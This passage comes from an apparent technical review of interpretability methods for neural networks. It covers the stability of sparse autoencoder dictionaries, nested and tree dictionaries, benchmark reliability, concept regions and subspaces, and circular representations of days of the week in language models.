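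Several differences between the experiments help explain the gap. Paulo and Belrose matched atoms one to one and required both the encoder and decoder directions to be similar, although the one-to-one rule made little difference. They also used larger dictionaries than earlier work on GPT-2, and agreement fell as dictionaries grew. Their main SAEs used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of atoms active, whereas the GPT-2 SAEs used a sparsity penalty. When Paulo and Belrose compared the two types, SAEs with a penalty agreed more.

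In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the sparsity rule by comparing SAEs with 16,384 atoms on the same layer of GPT-2. For each atom, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. They called an atom stable if this probability was at least 95 percent and unstable if it was at most 5 percent.

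| Sparsity rule | Average active atoms | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The penalty made atoms much more reproducible but worsened the reconstruction. This ranking may not hold everywhere. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) cites another study in which TopK SAEs were more consistent, and differences in the number of inactive atoms may partly explain this.

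Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the atoms are correct, because a training objective that rewards absorption does so in every run. Such agreement does seem to reflect something the network has learned, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable atoms fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions of the atoms could still score well.

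### Anchoring atoms to the data

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposed making dictionaries more reproducible by requiring every atom to be a weighted average of real activations. The large DINOv2 dictionary described earlier uses this constraint. In practice, the method averages the centres of 32,000 clusters of activations, and a relaxed version allows small deviations. On DINOv2, matched atoms from different runs had an average similarity of 0.93 with the relaxed version and 0.54 with an ordinary TopK SAE, and the relaxed version reconstructed activations almost as well.

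Brzozowski and Chung argue that this stability comes from a shared starting point. Every atom starts exactly at a cluster centre, and all runs use the same centres, so their dictionaries are identical before training. They distinguish stability (agreement at the end of training) from stabilization (convergence from different starting points). To test for stabilization, they gave the atoms of archetypal SAEs random starting points on Pythia 160M. The average distance between two runs' dictionaries, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity, fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. In ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence.

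They also started ordinary TopK SAEs from the cluster centres. On DINOv2, the distance between runs was then 0.068, compared with 0.243 for archetypal SAEs and 0.433 for ordinary ones with random starting points. In this experiment, the shared starting points were enough to make the runs stable, and the archetypal constraint made them less stable.

The evidence comes from images of a single class and one layer of a small language model, without any tuning, so the constraint might help in other settings. The objection also doesn't apply to every advantage that Fel and colleagues reported. On collages of four known objects, archetypal SAEs trained on DINOv2's activations detected each object with about 95 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for a TopK SAE.

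Shared starting points can affect other comparisons too. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in the public collection Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. They think an earlier success in matching the collection's atoms across layers probably depended on this.

### Unstable atoms in stable subspaces

Atoms that don't reappear tend to matter less. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, unstable atoms were active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned word fragments. Removing unstable atoms harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms to make up for the difference in frequency. Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar pattern in three language models, each with SAEs of two sizes. The least active atoms together carried about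 10 percent of the total activity, measured by squared weights, but accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the disagreement between runs.

Unstable atoms are not simply noise, however. Together, their directions occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable atoms, and much the same subspace in every run. The SAEs apparently found the same part of activation space but divided it into different atoms.

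Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data by placing 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but atoms for the crowded plane had about a 25 percent chance of reappearing. This shows that the explanation is possible, but it may not cover every unstable atom in GPT-2. SAEs could likewise use different sets of directions to represent concepts that lie along a curve, which a later section discusses.

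### When two atoms are the same

All these percentages depend on how "the same" is defined for two atoms, and most of the comparisons were based on the atoms' directions. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that similarity of direction and similarity of activation can disagree completely, even between dictionaries that reconstruct the activations perfectly. For example, two pieces of a split concept can share a direction without ever being active together.

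Conversely, atoms that point in different directions can be active together and have the same effect on the output. Suppose a concept always produces the activation (1, 1), and two dictionaries both describe it with atoms along (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first atom in one dictionary is at right angles to the second atom in the other, but the two are always active together. If the later layers use only the sum of the two neurons, removing either atom's contribution changes the output by the same amount.

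A match can also be partial. In two dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found an atom in each that responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method distributes each atom's activity among possible counterparts in the other dictionary. It assigned 99 percent of the first atom's activity to the second, but this made up only 55 percent of the second atom's total.

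How to compare two atoms depends on what they are used for. Atoms used to detect a concept are interchangeable if they are active on the same inputs, but atoms used for steering need to have the same effect. The figures of 94 and 30 percent do not directly measure either property.

### Suiting the dictionary to the task

Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for basic units by other methods or choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task. When they used the best single atom to detect properties such as the sentiment of a review, accuracy rose with dictionary size for some properties but not others. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse in a test of how selectively a concept could be removed by switching atoms off. Paulo and Belrose likewise treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features a model uses.

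Peng and colleagues instead recommend larger dictionaries with a suitable number of active atoms, which they expect to recover both broad and narrow concepts. Their results make this worth trying for anyone who needs both kinds. But someone with a particular task can compare dictionaries of several sizes on labelled examples without first deciding whether basic units exist.

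## Choosing a level of detail

Comparing dictionaries on a task requires choosing which settings to vary. Four affect how fine-grained the concepts are: the number of clusters or factors, the number of atoms in the dictionary (its width), the number of atoms that can be active at once, and the layer.

The number of clusters has the simplest effect on the level of detail. In the earlier example, a dog of breed *k* had the activation *u* + 0.5*v*ₖ. Suppose cats have activations of the same form, with a shared direction of their own at right angles to all the others. Dogs of different breeds are 0.71 apart, while every dog is 1.58 from every cat. With two clusters, *K*-means will usually separate dogs from cats, and with one cluster per breed it can separate all the breeds. With an intermediate number, some breeds get their own clusters and the rest stay together.

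With clustering and NMF, raising the number of concepts can change which ones are found, because these methods fit all their concepts again. A concept found with ten factors may have no counterpart among twenty. PCA keeps its first ten components when the user asks for twenty, but people find its components harder to recognise.

The level of detail also depends on the layer, which is why CRAFT goes back to earlier layers to break a concept into parts. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 atoms, about 100 of them active, on two layers of Gemma 2 2B. Detecting a word's first letter took an average of 1.10 atoms in layer 12 and 1.35 in layer 20, so splitting was worse in layer 20. Absorption was lower there, with a score of 0.11 compared with 0.19 in layer 12.

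### What wider dictionaries gain and lose

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds and scored them on eight measures, comparing dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 atoms.

Wider dictionaries generally preserved the language model's predictions better when their reconstructions replaced the original activations. Their atoms were also generally easier to interpret, judging by how well descriptions written by a language model predicted when the atoms would be active.

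Absorption worsened with width in every kind of SAE, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Most kinds also did worse on spurious correlation removal (SCR) as width grew. This test starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. The researchers switch off the few atoms most associated with gender and measure how much better the probe then identifies the profession. Switching off a few atoms will not remove "gender" if a wide dictionary has spread it over many.

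The best number of active atoms also depended on the purpose. Using fewer often made them easier to interpret, while using more improved the reconstruction and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They trained dictionaries of every width on the same amount of text, so some of the differences between widths may reflect how thoroughly each dictionary was trained.

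Small differences in these scores may also be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the tests in SAEBench, which he had helped to build. He ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. He used the spread to calculate how far apart two scores from single runs must be for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95 percent level.

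| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one atom, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one atom, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 atoms switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 atoms switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the atoms for one class harms that class's probe more than the probes for other classes. With 50 atoms switched off, an SAE would have to score almost twice the average before one could trust the improvement.

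SCR and TPP also failed more basic checks. With 500 atoms switched off, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean training makes an SAE worse. On synthetic data with known concepts, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR with 10 atoms than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries did. Chanin recommends against using either test.

This weakens the evidence that wide dictionaries separate concepts poorly, because part of that evidence came from SCR. The evidence from absorption is unaffected, but Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, because it detects one specific fault rather than measuring overall quality.

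### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE is an attempt to avoid choosing a single width. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the atoms in a fixed order and choose a series of sizes, such as the first 2,048 atoms, the first 8,192 and so on up to the whole dictionary. The encoder computes one code for the activation. For each size *m*, the decoder then rebuilds the activation from the first *m* atoms alone, and training minimises the sum of all the errors:

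‖*x* − *x̂*₍ₘ₁₎‖² + ‖*x* − *x̂*₍ₘ₂₎‖² + …

The first atoms appear in every term, so they have to be useful without the later ones. This favours broad, common concepts. Later atoms appear only in the terms for larger sizes and can add detail.

The absorption example shows why nesting helps. The parent concept occurs alone in 30 percent of activations, as (1, 0), and with its child in another 10 percent, as (1, 1). Suppose the nested dictionaries have one atom and two atoms. If the parent's atom is active on both kinds of activation, the one-atom dictionary has an error of 1 whenever the child is present, for an average of 0.1. If the child's atom has absorbed the parent, the parent's atom is inactive on (1, 1), so the error there is 2 and the average is 0.2. The full dictionary has no error with or without absorption, so the extra term penalizes absorption.

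Hedging can still reduce the error in a nested dictionary, however, because the first atoms form a small dictionary of their own. In this example, ignoring sparsity, the total error is lowest when the parent's atom tilts towards the child, to about (0.99, 0.16), which is roughly half as far as it tilts in a dictionary with only one atom.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with a known tree of concepts. A standard SAE absorbed the parent concepts, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree with only slight overlap between directions. They also found absorption in standard dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. The atom for female words was active on "Lily" in a dictionary of 300 atoms but not in one of 1,000, because the name had its own atom in the larger dictionary.

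Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE links narrow atoms to broad ones within the dictionary, which a Matryoshka SAE does not do. Each atom below the top level can have a parent at a higher level, and it can be active only when its parent is. The parent therefore can't be inactive while one of its children is active, although an atom elsewhere in the tree could still absorb it. Training also requires each level, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the activation.

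The tree changes during training, because a child assigned to a parent that is seldom active would rarely be active itself. The algorithm adds up the reconstruction error on the inputs that activate each parent and gives more children to parents with more error. It assigns children one at a time. At each step, it divides each parent's error by the number of children that parent would have if it received the next child, and picks the parent with the largest result. For example, if two parents have errors of 60 and 25 and there are four children to assign, the largest results are 60, 30, 25 and 20 in turn, so the first parent gets three children and the second gets one.

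Cao and colleagues compared SAEs with about 24,000 atoms on GPT-2 small. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and both did better than an ordinary TopK SAE. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than both of the others, but an unusually high number of their atoms were never active.

The comparison included a dictionary based on matching pursuit, the method of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). Matching pursuit selects one atom at a time, subtracts its contribution and then selects the atom that best fits what remains. This dictionary had the best reconstruction of the four but more splitting and absorption than the TopK SAE, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better hierarchy.

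### Penalising splitting and absorption directly

Jin and colleagues keep an ordinary, flat dictionary and add a penalty for spreading one concept over several atoms. Their method, C²R, compares each atom with the one whose direction is most similar to its own. The penalty for the pair is

ρ² × (‖*z*ᵢ‖ + ‖*z*ⱼ‖),

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative. ‖*z*ᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of atom *i*'s squared weights over a whole batch of inputs.

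Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 on four inputs. If one atom covers all four, its norm is √4 = 2, whereas if two atoms cover two inputs each, their norms add up to √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83. An ordinary sparsity penalty is the sum of the weights, which is 4 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The factor ρ² is meant to keep the penalty from affecting unrelated atoms. Removing it made the reconstruction much worse.

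One study compared four kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, training each kind five times. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalises atoms for having similar directions. The output score is 1 if the reconstructions leave the language model's predictions unchanged and 0 if they do as much damage as replacing the activations with zeros.

| Dictionary | Output score | Absorption | Atoms per letter | Similarity to nearest atom |
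|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.962 | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 |
| C²R | 0.963 | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 |

The Matryoshka SAE had by far the least absorption, and the gap to BatchTopK was much larger than the variation between runs. Its reconstruction was consistently but only slightly worse. Measured by the output score, the remaining damage rose from 3.8 to 4.0 percent.

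C²R removed about two thirds of the absorption with no loss in reconstruction, but its advantage over OrtSAE was within the margin of error, as were all the differences in splitting. C²R's atoms were also the least similar to one another, but this is weak evidence because its penalty directly discourages similarity.

A stronger penalty reduced absorption further but began to harm reconstruction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may also suppress distinct concepts whose atoms have similar directions. In the earlier example, the atoms for two breeds of dog had a similarity of 0.8, and C²R would penalise them even if the network treats the breeds differently.

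### Splitting concepts that people have named

Splitting can also be useful when a person has named a broad concept and wants to know what it contains. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) starts from a concept embedding model, a relative of the concept bottleneck model that represents each named concept by a vector instead of a single number. The model computes one vector for the concept's presence and another for its absence, then mixes them according to how likely the concept is to be present.

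Suppose one of the labels is "contains vegetables". The method, called Concept Splitting, has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the model and store the mixed vector for "contains vegetables".
2. Separate the images in which the model detects vegetables from those in which it doesn't.
3. Train an SAE on the vectors of each group. One atom might be active on onions and another on carrots.
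4. Treat each atom as a new label, which an image has if it activates the atom.

People can then name the new labels by looking at the images that activate them most. The researchers use the labels to train a second model, which estimates the probability of a broad concept, such as "contains vegetables", from the probabilities of its sub-concepts. If the most likely sub-concept of "contains vegetables" has a probability of 0.9, and the most likely one that implies no vegetables has a probability of 0.2, the estimate is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85.

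*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) added a further level of detail. It replaced the SAE with one in which each atom has its own small dictionary, which can contribute only when that atom is active. The concept "apple" can then contain the concept "red apple". The models were tested on bird species, animal classes and computer-generated kitchens, among other tasks.

| Task accuracy | Birds | Animals | Kitchens |
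|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 98% | 63% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 65% | 97% | 60% |
| Concept embedding model | 76% | 98% | 59% |
| With sub-concepts | 74% | 98% | 57% |
| With two levels of sub-concepts | 73% | 97% | 58% |

These models predict a label instead of rebuilding activations, so the relevant measure is task accuracy. The extra levels lower accuracy by at most three percentage points compared with a concept embedding model, and most of the gap to the ordinary network on birds existed before any concepts were split.

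The researchers checked the discovered concepts by matching them with labels they had held back. On birds, the new models detected the matched concepts with a score of about 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A bottleneck model that needs no concept labels scored 0.77, though its task accuracy was as high as the ordinary network's. These scores exclude discovered concepts that had no good match, so they don't show what share of the discoveries made sense. Correcting discovered concepts by hand often improved the model's predictions, but some corrections had no effect or made the predictions worse.

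### Whether the hierarchy belongs to the network

All these methods except C²R impose some form of hierarchy in advance, so a hierarchy in the result is not evidence that the network has one. In a Matryoshka SAE, for example, researchers choose the number of levels and their sizes. A concept's position in the order is also an imperfect guide to how general it is, because a common narrow concept can reduce the error more than a rare broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds that nesting does not guarantee that different training runs will produce the same atoms.

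Benchmarks give little help in choosing the number of levels. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of levels, with three runs of each. Only seven of 34 measures differed reliably between the versions, and four of those seven were measures of reconstruction.

Concept Splitting has a different weakness. To find sub-concepts of a concept such as "contains vegetables", it searches only images in which the model has detected vegetables. If the vectors for that concept also carry information about the table, the method could wrongly return an atom for wooden tables as a sub-concept of vegetables.

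Cao and colleagues applied their probe test, which had revealed the false link between time and politics, to parent-child links from each dictionary. Far more links passed in tree SAEs than in the other dictionaries. This shows that the tree captures more than which atoms are active together, although the training objective pushes the directions towards passing this test.

More independent evidence would come from a network's own vectors, without a dictionary. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for such evidence. They proved that, under a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis, a parent concept's vector should be at right angles to the child's vector minus the parent's. This is because going from "animal" to "mammal" narrows the meaning without making the thing described more or less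 of an animal. If "animal" is (2, 0) and "mammal" is (2, 1), the difference is (0, 1), which is at right angles to (2, 0).

They then estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3 from the vectors that these models use to score possible next words. The concepts came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. After they rescaled the space so that word vectors varied equally in every direction, the concept vectors largely had the predicted arrangement.

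The breed example assumes this arrangement, with *u* at right angles to 0.5*v*ₖ. It supports describing a terrier with one atom for "dog" and another for what distinguishes terriers, which is the description that ordinary sparsity penalties discourage. The result suggests that language models represent WordNet's human-made hierarchy, but it doesn't show whether they also have other hierarchies or whether they use this one in their computations. It also concerns only word vectors at the output, and intermediate layers might arrange concepts differently.

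### Different levels for different users

A user can also keep the network's units fixed and change how detailed the description is. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes a neuron with a logical formula such as "(cat and white) or dog". As in *Network Dissection*, the chosen description is the one whose matching image regions overlap most with the regions where the neuron is active. Earlier versions of this approach needed images in which people had outlined every concept. This paper uses a segmentation model that can outline whatever the user names, so the user can supply a separate list of concepts for each level of detail.

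One neuron in a bird classifier was explained using a list of species, colours and shapes, then a list of body parts, then both lists combined. The combined list gave the best overlap. The separate lists still added information, because a formula can hold only three concepts and the strongest ones can leave no room for the rest. The body-part list showed that the neuron responded to particular body parts as well as to species and colours.

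In a user study by La Rosa and Gilpin, 100 people rated explanations from 1 to 5. The questions included how many of the concepts matched the level of detail of the highlighted regions and how many were relevant to the task. For the bird classifier, the researchers compared their method with one limited to a fixed list of everyday objects, which often produced "bird" or "animal". The two methods scored almost the same on level of detail (3.27 for theirs and 3.22 for the other), but theirs scored much higher on relevance (4.30 compared with 2.59). "Bird" accurately describes a picture of a bird, but it doesn't explain why a classifier chose one species over another.

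There is little direct evidence about which level of detail different users want, but their purposes suggest some differences. A doctor using the network that grades diabetic retinopathy needs the signs that determine the grade, such as aneurysms. Separate atoms for aneurysms in bright and dark photographs would be a nuisance, because the distinction doesn't affect treatment. But if the network misses aneurysms mainly in dark photographs, the same distinction could be the most useful part of the explanation for someone debugging it.

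A dictionary with several levels could serve both. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies a Matryoshka SAE to the radiology model MAIRA-2, partly because nesting may reduce feature splitting. Hill and colleagues' models also let users make corrections at any level. For example, if a user tells the model that an image contains a red apple, the model can update "apple" as well.

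## Concepts as regions, subspaces and curved surfaces

Matryoshka and tree SAEs arrange atoms in levels, but each atom still has a single direction. Other researchers represent a concept by several directions together, or by a shape in activation space that need not be flat. This table runs from the most restrictive option to the least:

| Representation | What it is | What would count against it |
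|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One entry of the activation | Reading the concept well takes many neurons |
| Direction | One weighted sum of neurons, which gives a single number | Different values of the concept give the same number |
| Subspace | All the weighted sums of several directions | Only some positions in the subspace mean anything |
| Region | A set of activations with a boundary of any shape | A boundary fitted to some examples fails on new ones |
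| Curved surface | A curve or surface on which each position is a value of the concept | Positions between the known values mean nothing to the network |

A neuron is a direction along one axis, and a direction is a one-dimensional subspace. Unlike subspaces, regions and surfaces can be curved. Being inside a region shows only whether an activation has the concept, while its position on a curved surface also gives a value, such as a temperature or a date.

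### Regions with curved boundaries

A CAV describes a concept well only if a flat boundary separates the examples from the counterexamples. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Concept Activation Regions* that training a classifier doesn't guarantee such a boundary, because training only requires the classifier to separate the classes. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents tigers by (1, 1), zebras by (−1, −1), lions by (1, −1) and cows by (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three, but no line can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows, because the striped animals are at opposite corners of a square. A single CAV therefore can't identify the striped animals, even though the activations contain enough information to do so.

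Crabbé and van der Schaar instead compare an activation with the examples themselves. They use a kernel, a function that is large for two nearby activations and almost zero for distant ones. The density of a concept at a point is the average kernel value for the examples minus the average for the counterexamples. With the kernel *e*^(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance, the activation (1, 0.5) scores 0.39 for the striped animals and 0.06 for the plain ones. The density is 0.33, which is positive, so the activation counts as striped. In practice, they fit a support vector classifier, which uses the same kernel but stores only some of the examples. The activations it classifies as positive form the concept activation region, which can consist of several separate clusters.

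They compared regions with CAVs in networks that recognise handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and bird species, using 200 examples and 200 counterexamples of each concept. Regions classified new examples more accurately, especially in late layers. Late layers in these networks have fewer neurons, which makes it harder to find a flat boundary.

A curved boundary has no single direction at right angles to it, so the TCAV score does not apply. The TCAR score, which replaces it, is the share of a class's examples whose activations lie in the concept's region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the share of each class's examples that people had labelled with the concept. TCAR's correlations with this share were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, while TCAV's were 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52.

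This comparison favours TCAR because it is based on the share of images with a concept, which is what TCAR estimates. TCAV estimates whether the concept raises the class score. Regions are therefore better evidence that a concept is present than that it matters to the classifier. For example, if most photographs of St Bernards show grass and the classifier ignores it, "grass" should have a high TCAR score and no consistent effect on the class score.

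Flat boundaries can also be enough. Crabbé and van der Schaar used them to detect five standard tumour grades, with 90 to 100 percent accuracy, in a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer.

### Subspaces of several dimensions

Regions require a person to name the concept and supply examples. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, discover concepts without labels and represent each by a subspace. Their method, MCD, has five steps:

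1. Run a set of images through the network and collect the activation at each position of the last convolutional layer.
2. Write each activation as a weighted sum of as few of the others as possible. Activations in the same subspace can rebuild one another even if they are far apart.
3. Link the activations that help to rebuild each other, and divide them into clusters with many links inside and few between.
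4. Run PCA on each cluster and keep enough components to span it. These components define the concept's subspace.
5. Assign whatever lies outside all the concepts to a remainder.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and "fur" occupies the plane of the first two. The activation (3, 4, 2) then splits into a fur part, (3, 4, 0), and a remainder, (0, 0, 2). The length of the fur part, 5, measures how strongly fur is present. If the weights for the class "dog" are (1, 0.5, −0.5), fur contributes 3 + 2 = 5 to the class score and the remainder contributes −1, for a total of 4 plus a constant. The contributions always add up to the score, apart from the constant, because after this layer the network only averages the positions and takes a weighted sum.

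MCD also has its own measure of completeness, which depends on the class's weights instead of on accuracy:

η = 1 − |*w*⊥|² / |*w*|²,

where *w* is the list of weights and *w*⊥ is the part of it in the remainder. In the example, the squared length of the weights is 1.5 and the remainder's share is 0.25, so "fur" alone has a completeness of 0.83.

For a version of ResNet-50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class to reach a completeness of 0.5 across ten ImageNet classes. ICE, which uses one direction per concept, needed 146.7, about 30 times as many. However, the comparison used ICE with PCA rather than with non-negative matrix factorisation, which produces concepts that people recognise more easily. MCD's concepts also averaged 44 dimensions each, or about 210 per class, so its explanations had fewer concepts but used more dimensions than ICE's.

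A completeness of 0.5 is still far above the 0.10 expected for a random 210-dimensional subspace of the 2,048-dimensional layer. But making concepts bigger is an easy way to get a high score. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that a single concept could cover most of the layer, which would explain nothing. When they replaced their clustering method with *K*-means, 2.7 concepts were enough, but these had 75 dimensions each and looked very broad and hard to tell apart.

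Large subspaces can be hard to understand even when their contributions add up exactly. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) noted in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that MCD highlights blocky areas of an image that may not follow the edges of any object. Their version, HU-MCD, first divides each image with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. It then runs each segment through the classifier, masking the rest of the image inside the layers instead of filling it with an artificial colour. The clustering and the subspaces work as in MCD.

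In one study, 41 participants saw a highlighted part of an image and chose which of five concepts it belonged to. They were right 70 percent of the time with HU-MCD, 43 percent with ACE and 31 percent with MCD, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Participants called half of MCD's concepts recognisable, but they often gave several concepts of one class the same description. The improvement from MCD to HU-MCD probably comes from the segments, because people helped to annotate the images used to train the segmentation model. Subspaces can't explain the improvement, since both methods use them.

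MCD's strength is faithfulness. According to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, its importance scores make it possible to reconstruct the network's output faithfully.

### Days of the week on a circle

MCD's subspaces are large, but a concept may need only two dimensions. Suppose a network places the days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at 51.4. Projecting each day's activation onto the axis that points to Monday gives the cosine of the day's angle. This is 1 for Monday and 0.623 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so this direction cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday.

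Another direction can give seven different readings, but not in a useful order. Along the direction at 12.9 degrees, the days from highest reading to lowest are Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday and Friday. Two perpendicular directions give each day a pair of readings, such as (0.623, 0.782) for Tuesday and (0.623, −0.782) for Sunday. Moving one day forward is then the same rotation from any starting day.

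*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a concept with several dimensions is irreducible, meaning that it is more than a collection of simpler ones. A concept is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that are never active together, as with separate directions for each breed of dog. A circle cannot be split in either way, because its two coordinates constrain each other. On a circle of radius 1, for example, if one coordinate is 0.623, the other can only be 0.782 or −0.782.

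To find such concepts, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE atoms with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. The groups behind these circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, also had circles for days and months. The researchers did not know why they found so few other shapes that they could interpret.

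The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 questions about days, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. At the word for the starting day, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt that started from the new day. When they tried other points in the plane, inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle's center.

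Intervening on the plane is therefore enough to change the answer, but this does not show that the models calculate by rotating around the circle. A model may also have a circle without using it. GPT-2 had one for the days of the week but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

### A circle or seven separate points

Engels and colleagues also found that the words "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) and found that the days behave more like seven separate states.

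They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, then moved activations around it in equal steps in an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The pattern also appeared in Mistral 7B and, less consistently, in GPT-2 XL. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier produced smooth changes in the output, but they steered activations in a layer close to the output, so few later layers could alter the result.

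Next, they looked for anything the model might represent between two days. Clock times shifted the activations along the curve, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step in a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

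Less certain wording, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than towards the other day, so the gaps between days stayed empty here too. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

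These results are strong evidence against the continuous reading for days of the week, which have only seven values. We can conclude less from them about concepts that vary continuously, such as colour. The sensitivity evidence is weaker than the rest, because part of the effect came from the scores for the day names themselves.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of the circle that needs only one-dimensional features. They trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia text. When two words often appear together, picking up some of one while reading the other can improve the reconstruction, so training favors giving them similar directions. The learned directions included clusters of related words and circles of calendar terms.

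The months form a circle in this way if the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The main patterns of variation are then usually a cosine wave and a sine wave over the twelve months, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. The network would have a separate feature for each month and no single feature for position in the year.

The interventions by Engels and colleagues do not rule out seven separate states, because the information about the day would lie in the same plane whether the model represents the days as a circle or as separate states. Seven separate states also fit Prieto and colleagues' account well. Evidence that later layers apply one operation, such as a rotation, to every day alike would favour a circular concept. Gupta and colleagues cite work on Llama by Feucht and others, who found that a model can arrange a cyclic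 concept in a circle without using the circle for its calculations.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

If a network stores a concept on a curved surface, an SAE can rebuild the surface even if none of its atoms represents it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways this can happen. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface.) They assume that an activation is a sum of points, each from a different surface. A surface's embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it, which is two for a circle.

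- In capture, a fixed group of atoms, no larger than the embedding dimension, rebuilds every point on the surface.
- In shattering, each atom is active on its own patch of the surface, and the patches hardly overlap.
- In dilution, several atoms are active at each point and neighbouring points share some of them, but no small group covers the whole surface.

Suppose the circle of days has radius 1 and centre (2, 2). Two atoms along the axes capture the circle, because both are active for every day and their weights give the day's position. Monday, at (3, 2), has weights of 3 and 2, which total 5. Seven atoms, one pointing to each day, shatter the circle. The Monday atom alone then rebuilds Monday with a weight of √13, or about 3.61. A sparsity penalty favours shattering here because the total weight is lower, which is also why it favours combining "red" and "triangle".

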